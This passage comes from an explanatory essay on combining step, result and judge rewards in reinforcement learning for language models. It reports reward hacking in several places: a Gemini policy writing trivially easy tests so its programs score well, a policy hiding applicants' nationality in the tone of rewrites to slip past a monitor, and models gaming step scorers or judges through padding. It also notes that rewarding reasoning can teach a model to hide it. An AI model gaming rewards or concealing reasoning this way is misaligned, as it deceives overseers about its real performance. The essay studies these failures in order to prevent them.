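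The proof addresses policies that skip the reasoning. It doesn't cover a policy that has learned to write steps that a flawed scorer rates highly. The result is therefore a better argument for accurate step scores than for scores from a learned model, which may be wrong.

Ordinary benchmarks may also fail to reveal shortcuts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) proposes a check called the oracle performance gap, which compares a model trained on the usual training questions with one trained on the test questions. If training on the test questions brings almost no advantage, the test can't distinguish general skill from pattern matching, and a model could take shortcuts and still get an excellent score.

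*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that how often models reach right answers through wrong reasoning depends on the task. This was extremely rare for every model tested on 500 MATH problems, because there are so many possible answers that faulty reasoning seldom lands on the right one. It was frequent when models had to say which of two responses was better, because a random guess is right half the time. The MATH result is less favourable to process rewards than Uesato and colleagues' 2022 result, and models have improved a great deal since then.

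Models that score other models routinely judge pairs of responses, so this weakness affects the rewards themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined it in 19 recent models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also presented at ACL 2026. They split experts' written reasons for preferring one response into separate points and measured how many of those points each model found. In one case, two responses offered advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second because the first omitted the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they also noted that the second lacked an idea. OpenAI's o3 chose the second response too and found three of the four points. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but found none of the points, and it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Across the test, o3-mini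 chose correctly about as often as o3 but found only around half as many of the experts' points. Even the best models found only about 40% of them.

The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", which usually means a model is pretending to share its trainers' goals. Nothing in the experiment suggests pretence. But a policy can easily game a judge that rewards the words "Under 100 Characters", whatever the reason for the judge's mistake.

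To train a better judge, the researchers multiplied the two scores:

reward = score for the reasons × score for the verdict

A correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so good reasons for a wrong choice earn nothing. The score for the reasons also depends on their order. If the experts gave four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, it gets (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its first and second reasons match, it gets (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this method raised the share of matched points from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on two tests of judges rose by 3 and 7 percentage points. Training another model with the judge improved that model's creative writing by 7%. The method still relies on experts who explain their choices, and agreement with those explanations is itself a proxy for good judgement.

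*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shares DeepSeek's objection that a policy can game a learned step scorer. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared contract, for example that a step takes a list of prices and returns a number. No one has to label the steps, but 132 would satisfy the contract in this example just as 129.60 would.

### Approval without credit for later results

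If a trainer adds up the rewards for all the steps, an early step can still earn credit by making later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), designed a training method to remove that credit. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, connects the idea to Ought's essay and to earlier proposals by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

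Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose an action i that maximises its own reward plus the rewards expected afterwards:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds an approval score:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

To give the approval, an overseer estimates how much the action improves the chances of doing well on the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer can recognize as valuable. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns an undeserved reward through two or more actions, none of which would be enough alone.

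In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests that it passed. The model could game this scoring by writing correct tests that were very easy to pass, such as tests that all expected the same output.

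Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 1.0 for correctness, but the resulting program passes all of the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a discount credits the test-writing step with 2.0 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favors easy tests. MONA credits the step with 1.0 in both cases, so it doesn't favor either kind.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten runs with each method, using the same scores in both. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write easy tests and earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced lower measured reward but better programs. Runs with both methods tried the loophole during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it. The setup was artificial because the researchers had told the model to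 act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the same experiment, the policy could still have stored the expected answers, like attempt B in the invoicing example. It could also earn reward by making a poor step look good to the overseer, much like attempt C. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. If the steps are a model's private reasoning, rewarding them could also teach the model to hide that reasoning.

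The method also fails if the approval comes from observed outcomes. In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using the rewrites. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. In one version, they based the approval for each rewrite on the decision a frozen model made from it. The policy learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite, and the frozen model used that signal in its decision. Farquhar and colleagues rule out labels from sampled continuations because they work in much the same way. The cheapest way to label steps therefore gives up much of the safety that Ought wanted from process feedback.

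Dropping credit for later results can make it harder for a policy to learn good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a policy trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. A compromise is to give each action credit for the next few rewards. In a small simulated world where the agent could block a camera to score twice, crediting actions for rewards further ahead tended to improve performance but also led the agent to block the camera more often.

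They therefore recommended better monitoring rather than MONA for most systems of the time, because developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. That was in January 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

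## The case for combining steps and results, with the result in control

A trainer who has both a checked result and a score for every step must combine them into one reward. Supporters of the middle position want the step scores to guide learning without ever giving a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. Whether that happens depends on how the trainer combines them, and the most natural method can still give the wrong answer the higher reward.

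That way is addition. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let p₁ to pₙ be the step scores, and let λ be the weight of the steps:

reward = R + λ(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

When a process reward model gives a reward at every step, trainers can end up summing those rewards without choosing to. This is because the usual objective in reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues explain, is the expected sum of all the rewards in an attempt.

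### Two attempts and five rules

Suppose a model makes two attempts at the same mathematics problem. The short attempt has four steps with a score of 0.9 each, and its answer is right. The long attempt has twelve steps with a score of 0.7 each, and its answer is wrong. Addition gives:

short attempt: 1 + 3.6λ

long attempt: 0 + 8.4λ

The long attempt, which is wrong, earns more once 4.8λ exceeds 1, or at any weight above about 0.21. It wins because it has more steps, even though the scorer rated every step of the short attempt higher. With 40 steps of the same quality, it would win at a weight of just over 0.04, so no fixed weight is safe if the model can keep writing.

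*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which attempt earns the most reward.

The table compares addition with four alternatives at a step weight of 0.5.

| Rule | Short, right | Long, wrong | When the long attempt wins |
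|---|---|---|---|
| Result plus sum of steps | 2.80 | 4.20 | λ above 0.21 |
| Result plus mean of steps | 1.45 | 0.35 | Never |
| Result plus lowest step | 1.45 | 0.35 | Never |
| Gate: mean of steps counts only if the answer is right | 1.45 | 0 | Never |
| Sum of steps, with λ falling from 0.5 to 0 | 2.80, later 1 | 4.20, later 0 | Until λ falls to 0.21 |

Averaging the step scores removes the advantage of length. It also guarantees that no wrong attempt can outscore a right one if step scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is below 1, because two means can't differ by more than 1. This guarantee is easy to lose. If step scores run from −1 to 1, λ has to stay below 0.5, and a trainer who rescales step and result scores separately may not know the effective weight.

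Another pair of attempts shows that, at higher weights, using the mean step score can rank a wrong answer above a right one. One attempt reaches the right answer by a sound but unusual method that the scorer doesn't recognise, so each of its four steps gets 0.4. The other contains one fatal mistake, which gets 0, and nine harmless restatements of the problem, which get 1.0 each. The means are 0.4 and 0.9, so the padded attempt gets the higher total reward once λ exceeds 2. When both attempts are wrong, the mean rewards padding even at low weights. An attempt with one good step and one fatal step averages 0.5, and adding eight restatements raises its average to 0.9.

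Using the lowest step score handles this pair correctly at any weight, because the padded attempt gets 0 and padding can't raise a minimum. But a single mistaken mark can now decide the whole step score, and improving any step except the weakest earns nothing. A model can also keep its lowest score high by writing fewer, larger steps, which are harder to judge. This goes against Farquhar and colleagues' advice to keep steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

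Another option is to use the step scores early in training, when the model needs the most guidance, and then phase them out. If λ falls evenly from 0.5 to 0 over 1,000 updates, addition favours the long attempt for the first 583. This rule guarantees only that the result alone counts by the end, so habits from the early phase may survive. If the model has almost stopped producing right answers by then, GRPO has almost nothing to correct it with. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts such schedules among twelve families of changing rewards and points out that the established safety guarantees apply to fixed rewards.

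Researchers have compared some of these rules in training, using methods such as PURE and PROF, but those comparisons belong in a discussion of whether models game step scores in practice.

### Counting the steps only when the answer is right

The gate puts the result most firmly in control:

reward = R × (1 + λ × mean step score)

Under a gate, a wrong attempt earns nothing, however good its steps look. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their judge with a stricter gate, multiplying the score for its reasons by the score for its verdict. A gate should still combine step scores by their mean or minimum, because a sum would reward padding right answers with extra steps.

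The drawback is that all failed attempts get the same reward. A solution with eleven sound steps and a slip at the end gets no more than a blank page. Step scores could help most on hard problems, but most attempts at those problems fail, so the scores contribute almost nothing there.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how abruptly learning can stop without partial credit. The researchers rewarded models only for producing an exact line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 training steps, then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which initially produced it about 0.5% of the time, never learned. In a group of sixteen attempts, a model with a 3.5% success rate has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with only 8% for a model with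 a 0.5% success rate.

Clay and colleagues report that training can teach a model things it almost never did before, if the reward is dense enough and correct. For the film line, they gave credit for closeness to the target. For a competition maths problem, a judge gave partial credit for any of five key parts of the solution. They chose a single problem so they could make these scores accurate, and they call the setup idealised. A general process reward model would have to be accurate on problems its builders had never seen.

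A gate is also only as accurate as its checker. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to verify, for instance because the same answer can be written in several valid ways. The strictest program accepted 0.3% of wrong answers but recognised only 10.1% of right ones. If that program controlled the gate, about nine in ten right answers would get no reward for their steps either. The best program accepted no wrong answers and recognised 68.4% of right ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold recognised 91.7% of right answers but also accepted 46.4% of wrong ones.

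Tao and colleagues therefore designed HERO, which replaces the closed gate with two separate bands. A program first sorts the attempts into right and wrong. A reward model then ranks the attempts within each group, and HERO stretches its scores to fit a fixed range:

wrong attempts: from −α to +α

right attempts: from 1 − β to 1 + β

With α and β both at 0.1, wrong attempts score between −0.1 and 0.1 and right ones between 0.9 and 1.1. Failed attempts now get different scores, so the model can learn from a group in which all of them fail. The two ranges don't overlap only if α + β is less than 1. HERO's reward model scores whole responses, but a trainer could use the mean or minimum of the step scores instead. Tao and colleagues found that simply blending the two scores tended to destabilise training, while HERO outperformed training with either the program or the reward model alone.

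Narrow bands offer less protection than they seem to when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four attempts in a group are wrong and earn −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as if the rewards had been −1, 0, 0 and 1. So on problems the model can't yet solve, making α smaller doesn't reduce the learned scorer's effect on training. A trainer who wants to avoid this has to skip such groups or reduce their influence separately, but skipping them leaves the model with no training signal on those problems, as the gate does.

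All the rules so far compare finished attempts, but a model learns methods, which succeed only some of the time. Suppose a blunt method is right 60% of the time with a mean step score of 0.3, and a tidy method is right 50% of the time with a mean of 0.9. At a weight of 0.5, adding the mean step score gives the blunt method an average reward of 0.75 and the tidy one 0.95. With the gate, the averages are 0.69 for the blunt method and 0.725 for the tidy one. Both rules favour the less accurate method, although neither ranks a wrong attempt above a right one.

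With the gate, a trainer can at least limit how much accuracy is lost. A method can't earn a higher average reward than an alternative unless its accuracy is at least 1/(1 + λ) of the alternative's, where λ is the weight given to the steps. If λ is 0.5, accuracy could fall from 60% to as low as 40%. If λ is 0.1, it could fall to about 55%.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Misleading bonuses were a problem long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, so they added an extra reward to guide learning, a method called reward shaping. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of what went wrong in the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal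 but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen simplifies the problem to an agent moving along a row of positions. Every move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

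The fix is to subtract the bonus of 3 whenever the agent moves back. The round trip then earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher where the prospects are better. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward

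F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount that the trainer applies to later rewards. Over an attempt that passes through the situations s₀, s₁ and so on to s_T, the extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, in the next bracket, with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

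If the final situation has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. For a language model, s₀ is the prompt, which is the same for every attempt at a question. The extras therefore shift every attempt's total by the same amount, so they can't change the order of attempts or methods. In the earlier example, the blunt method would keep its lead of 0.1 over the tidy one.

The same cancellation works from any point in the middle of an attempt. If Q(s, a) is the reward that the policy can expect from action a in situation s onwards, the extras change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the extras don't change which action is best.

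This holds even if the potential is badly wrong. A scorer that gives nonsense high scores will slow learning down, but maximising the total reward will still mean getting right answers. Of the five rules above, only the falling weight offers this protection, and only once it has reached zero.

*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, notes that Porteus published results of this kind in 1975, and that Ng and colleagues proved only a partial converse. Only potential differences are safe to add in every environment, but other additions may be safe in a particular one. Text, for example, only grows, so a language model can't return to an earlier situation as the bicycle did. It can still collect unearned bonuses by writing more steps, and potential-based shaping prevents this too. If the potential stays at 0.7 from the first step until the last, the steps in between earn nothing, and the last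 step takes the 0.7 away.

A good potential is an estimate of the reward still to come. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per move, and its intended moves succeeded only 80% of the time. They set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

For a language model, the natural choice is the chance of reaching the right answer. In the earlier solution that charged tax on the undiscounted price, the chance of success estimated from sampled continuations was 0.75, 0.875 and 0.125 after the first three steps. If the chance at the start was 0.6, also an invented figure, and γ is 1, the extras are as follows.

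| Step | Potential after it | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1: price of three items | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 2: discount | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 3: tax on the wrong price | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| 4: total, end of attempt | 0 | −0.125 |

The extras sum to −0.6, as they would for a correct attempt at the same question. But a trainer who credits each step separately can see where this attempt went wrong, which a gate would have hidden.

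*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a signal of the same shape for formal proofs that a program called Lean can check. The signal's potential rises while the proof has no errors and collapses at the first one. The paper presents this as a model of a good step signal but doesn't claim the formal guarantee for its own training.

### What the guarantee requires

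The final potential has to be zero, and the shaping has to use the same discount as the rest of training. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states both conditions for process rewards. If a trainer uses the scorer's last mark as the final potential, the shaping rewards no longer cancel, and a model can get more reward by ending with a paragraph that the scorer rates highly. A mismatched discount has a subtler effect. If later rewards count in full but the shaping uses 0.99, each step with a constant potential of 0.7 reduces the reward by 0.007, a small penalty for length.

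*SHAPE* (2026) builds on potential-based shaping to train models to reason, but deliberately makes the discount depend on length. It reports better results with fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover a discount that varies like this unless the rest of the reward uses the same discount.

The potential should also stay fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from a model's predictions of how much text remains, recommends freezing that model during training because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. The course notes mention later theory that allows potentials to vary over time, but only if each extra reward is still a proper difference between the potentials at the two moments. A bonus that a designer simply raises or lowers doesn't meet this condition.

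*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a policy to control the software around an AI agent, restates the theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It also shows that rewards for patterns of action can change the best policy. Rewarding the invoicing agent each time it runs the tests would be one example. Its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the quality of the final work.

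The choice of training method matters most. Potential-based extra rewards add the same −Φ(s₀) to every attempt's total, so if GRPO uses only the totals, subtracting the group's average removes them and the training update is the same as for the result alone. They can help only if the trainer gives credit step by step.

Once a trainer does that within a GRPO group and rescales the numbers, the theorem no longer describes the procedure exactly. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, rewards the change in a probe's score between two points of an attempt, which has the form of a potential difference. But because GRPO normalises the rewards and the probe only approximates the prospects, the paper presents the theorem as an argument for the design and doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole training process.

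### Subtracting the average step score

Most process reward models score how good a step is, and their scores aren't differences of a potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose a correction that works on any step scores. Once an attempt is finished, the trainer subtracts the attempt's mean step score from each of them:

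new score of step t = score of step t − mean score of all steps in the attempt

The new scores in each attempt always sum to zero. Every step scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 in the short attempt and 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 in the long one, so the attempts' rewards are 1 and 0 at any weight. In the padded attempt, each of the nine restatements gets +0.1 and the fatal step gets −0.9.

As with potentials, the correction makes the extras cancel out when training uses only the total for the attempt. A GRPO trainer who adds everything up would get the same updates without the process reward model, and would save the compute needed to run it. The extras help only if the trainer credits each step separately, because the −0.9 would then discourage the fatal step in particular.

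Here, subtracting the mean protects less than a potential does, because the adjusted step scores sum to zero over the whole attempt but not necessarily from a given step onward. Suppose two attempts share ten opening steps that score 0.5 each. One ends with two blunt steps that score 0.2 each and a right answer, which earns 1. The other ends with two polished steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong answer, which earns 0. The mean step scores are 0.45 and 0.57, so after subtraction the blunt steps score −0.25 each and the polished steps +0.33 each. If the step weight is 1 and the trainer credits step 11 with all the reward from that step onward, it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the first attempt and 0 + 0.67 = 0.67 in the second. The attempts still total 1 and 0, but step 11 gets more credit in the attempt with the wrong answer.

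This can happen because the mean depends on steps the model hasn't yet written when it chooses the current one. The correction is a version of generalized reward matching (GRM), in which later deductions offset earlier bonuses. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proved that every valid GRM reward is equivalent to a potential-based one, but it assumed the shaping was "future-agnostic", meaning that an extra couldn't depend on what came later. Forbes and colleagues drop part of that assumption to make the method simpler and better suited to language models. They prove that the best policy stays the same. For whole attempts, this follows because the extras sum to zero.

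Their other method, ADOPS, leaves more of the step scores in the total. It lowers a wrong attempt's extras only enough to keep its total below that of the best right attempt, and it raises the extras of right attempts to match the best of them. With a step weight of 1, the short, right attempt earns 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. The long, wrong attempt would earn 8.4, but ADOPS cuts it to just under 4.6.

The right answer still has the highest total, but only by a small margin. If the same group contains two more wrong attempts with totals of 2, GRPO gives both the short and the long attempt an advantage of about +1 and the other two about −1. The update then reinforces a wrong answer almost as strongly as the right one, so a rule can preserve the best policy and still produce a bad update.

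Forbes and colleagues tested their corrections on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions from a broad knowledge and reasoning test. Each reasoning step is labelled 1 for good or −1 for poor, and each attempt has a mark for its final answer. For every question, they added the step labels to the result and identified the attempts with the highest total. They repeated this after applying each correction, including DELTA, a method from 2024. The table gives shares of all attempts.

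| Reward | Right, top total | Right, lower total | Wrong, top total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps plus result, uncorrected | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| DELTA | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM (mean subtracted) | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% overstates the problem because it includes every right attempt that scored below another right attempt, perhaps only because it was shorter. A designer might even want such a preference among right answers. The 3.2% is more informative. Only 10.6% of attempts had a top total under the uncorrected reward, so about 30% of the top-scoring attempts were wrong. Some of them may belong to questions that no attempt answered correctly, where there was nothing better to reward.

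The two corrections' perfect scores do little more than confirm the algebra. Once the mean is removed, an attempt's total equals its result, so a wrong attempt can't outscore a right one. Forbes and colleagues re-scored existing attempts and did not train a model. They found that plain addition would often have given the highest reward to the wrong attempt, but they did not test how much a model would exploit this in training, or whether the corrected step scores would help it learn faster than the result alone.

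## The case for many judges and many criteria

The rules for combining steps with results all require a result that someone can check. Suppose the company with the faulty invoicing program also wants a model to write apologies to the customers it overcharged. An answer matcher can't score an apology, so a language model has to judge the letters, and training will favour whatever that judge overrates. One response is to use several judges, in the hope that a letter that fools one won't fool the others.

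How much extra judges help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges passes a bad letter 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass it only 0.8% of the time, and a majority passes it 10.4% of the time. If they always err together, both figures are 20%, and the extra judges add work without catching any more bad letters.

### What an average of several judges is worth

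A group of judges whose scores a trainer combines into one is called an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each judge's score as the true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ² (its average squared size), and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The mean score of J judges then has an error of (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. Its variance contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J²:

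variance of the mean error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With independent errors this would be σ²/J. A correlated ensemble is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or street add less information than strangers do. The table sets σ² to 1.

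| Judges | Correlation ρ | Effective number | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.36 |

If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, adding more judges can't raise their effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, going from five judges to fifty adds the equivalent of about 0.3 independent judges, while replacing the five with five whose errors correlate at 0.2 adds more than one. The correlation can be high even among models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

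These formulas use only correlations between pairs of judges. As Afrin and Shihab note, such correlations don't determine how often all the judges fail at once, and a policy could exploit those shared failures most easily.

### Searching for overrated answers

The variance describes the error on a typical answer, not on the high-scoring ones that training and selection favour. Afrin and Shihab analyse the simpler case, in which a model writes K candidates and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. They assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. On average, the ensemble then overrates its chosen candidate by at most

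√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The judges may also be too generous to every answer to a particular prompt. That adds a constant to the overrating, but it can't change which candidate wins.

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. If zₖ is the ensemble's error on candidate k, then for any positive number λ

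average of the largest zₖ ≤ (1/λ) log(sum of the averages of exp(λzₖ)) ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The first step replaces the largest exponential with the sum of all of them, and the second uses the assumption about large errors. Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

For 100 candidates, log K is about 4.61. Five independent judges have v = 0.2, so the bound is 1.36 times the standard deviation of one judge's error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6 and the bound rises to 2.35. Using fifty such judges lowers it only to 2.17. The bound also rises, though slowly, as the search covers more candidates. With v = 0.2, it goes from 1.36 for 100 candidates to 1.92 for 10,000.

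The actual overrating is usually smaller than the bound. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of J, ρ and K, average overrating never exceeded 56% of the bound. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one. This second bound is twice as large, and the simulated losses stayed below 12% of it.

The bound can also cover a search that uses earlier scores to propose new candidates, but only if the judges' errors still meet the same conditions given those earlier scores. Reinforcement learning can break this requirement by moving the policy towards outputs that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab also exclude the case where the policy and judges change together. Their theorem is therefore a stronger argument for using several judges to choose among finished answers than for training a policy against them.

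### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

A trainer might hope to catch overrated letters by looking for disagreement. To see why this can fail, split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, and the shared error c doesn't affect it. Suppose five judges have no shared error and Var(u) = 1. Their mean error has a variance of 0.2, and their expected disagreement is 0.8. If half of each judge's error variance is shared instead, the mean error has a variance of 0.6 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. The second ensemble looks more dependable because its judges agree more, but its mean error has three times the variance.

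No calculation on the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges each give a letter 8 out of 10. The letter may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and have gained 2 points from every judge for being long. The scores are the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the trainer needs an outside check, such as a human reader or an exact test, or an assumption about how shared errors arise.

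An anchor makes mistakes too. If it underrates a letter by 1, every judge appears to overrate that letter by 1, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The trainer measures the judges' errors against each anchor and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which removes the anchors' errors.

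That independence is most plausible when the anchors work differently, such as an exact test and a judge from outside the ensemble. For an apology letter, there is no exact test. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school arithmetic but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Auditing an ensemble also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of arithmetic answers, the guaranteed limit on the error was too wide to be useful, and a precise limit would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

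### Mean, lowest score or penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of how to combine reward models. A trainer can use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The table compares these rules on three letters, using invented scores from 0 to 1 for five judges. The penalty is twice the variance of the scores.

| Letter | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
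|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Charming | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Long | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the charming letter above the plain one, but the other two rules rank the plain one higher. They are right to do so if the fifth judge noticed that the charming letter never mentions a refund, but not if that judge just marks letters down for using exclamation marks. As with step scores, taking the lowest score lets a single mistake decide the result. Taking the lowest score also requires the judges to use a common scale, because otherwise the harshest judge will decide almost every case. A penalty lets the designer choose how much a dissenting judge counts.

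If the long letter deserves only 0.6 and all five judges overrate it by 0.3, all three rules still rank it first. A shared error raises the mean and the lowest score by the same amount and leaves the penalty unchanged.

Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules on real answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school arithmetic problem, and five reward models judged them. About 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, the lowest score and the penalty gave 13 each, and the best single judge gave 9. The differences between the rules are too small to favour any of them over the mean. But using all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with the average single judge (plausible range 0.3 to 5.8).

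An earlier audit, which measured quality with a held-out judge, found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single model, the four reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 33% to 46%, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% to 16%. Because the experiment compared particular models, their individual strengths may explain part of the difference. These audits all concern selection, but earlier training experiments that Afrin and Shihab review also found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without ending it.

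*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is more cautious than the lowest-score rule. It trains the policy against the worst true reward that could have a given correlation with the proxy, rather than against the lowest of a few scores. That correlation applies only to the behaviour of a reference policy, typically the model before this training, so behaviour that the reference policy never shows could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation.

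### Splitting quality into criteria

Several judges measure the same quality several times. A rubric instead breaks quality into written criteria with weights, and a judge marks each one as met or not met. In the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, desired features have positive weights and faults have negative ones:

reward = (weights of desired features present + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sizes of all the weights)

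For the apology letter, the company might give +5 for stating the right refund amount, +3 for saying when the money will arrive and −2 for blaming the customer.

| Letter | Right amount | Date | Blames customer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7 |
| B | No | Yes | No | (0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8 |
| Blank page | No | No | No | (0 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.2 |

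Under the first formula, a blank page earns 0.2 because it doesn't blame the customer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives another common formula, which subtracts the penalties, divides by the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The four rewards become 0.625, 0.375, 0.75 and 0. The choice of formula usually makes no difference in GRPO, because the second formula only shifts and rescales the first, and GRPO removes both changes when it normalises the group. The choice does matter when the limit applies. For example, a letter that only blames the customer scores below a blank page under the first formula, but the two score the same under the second.

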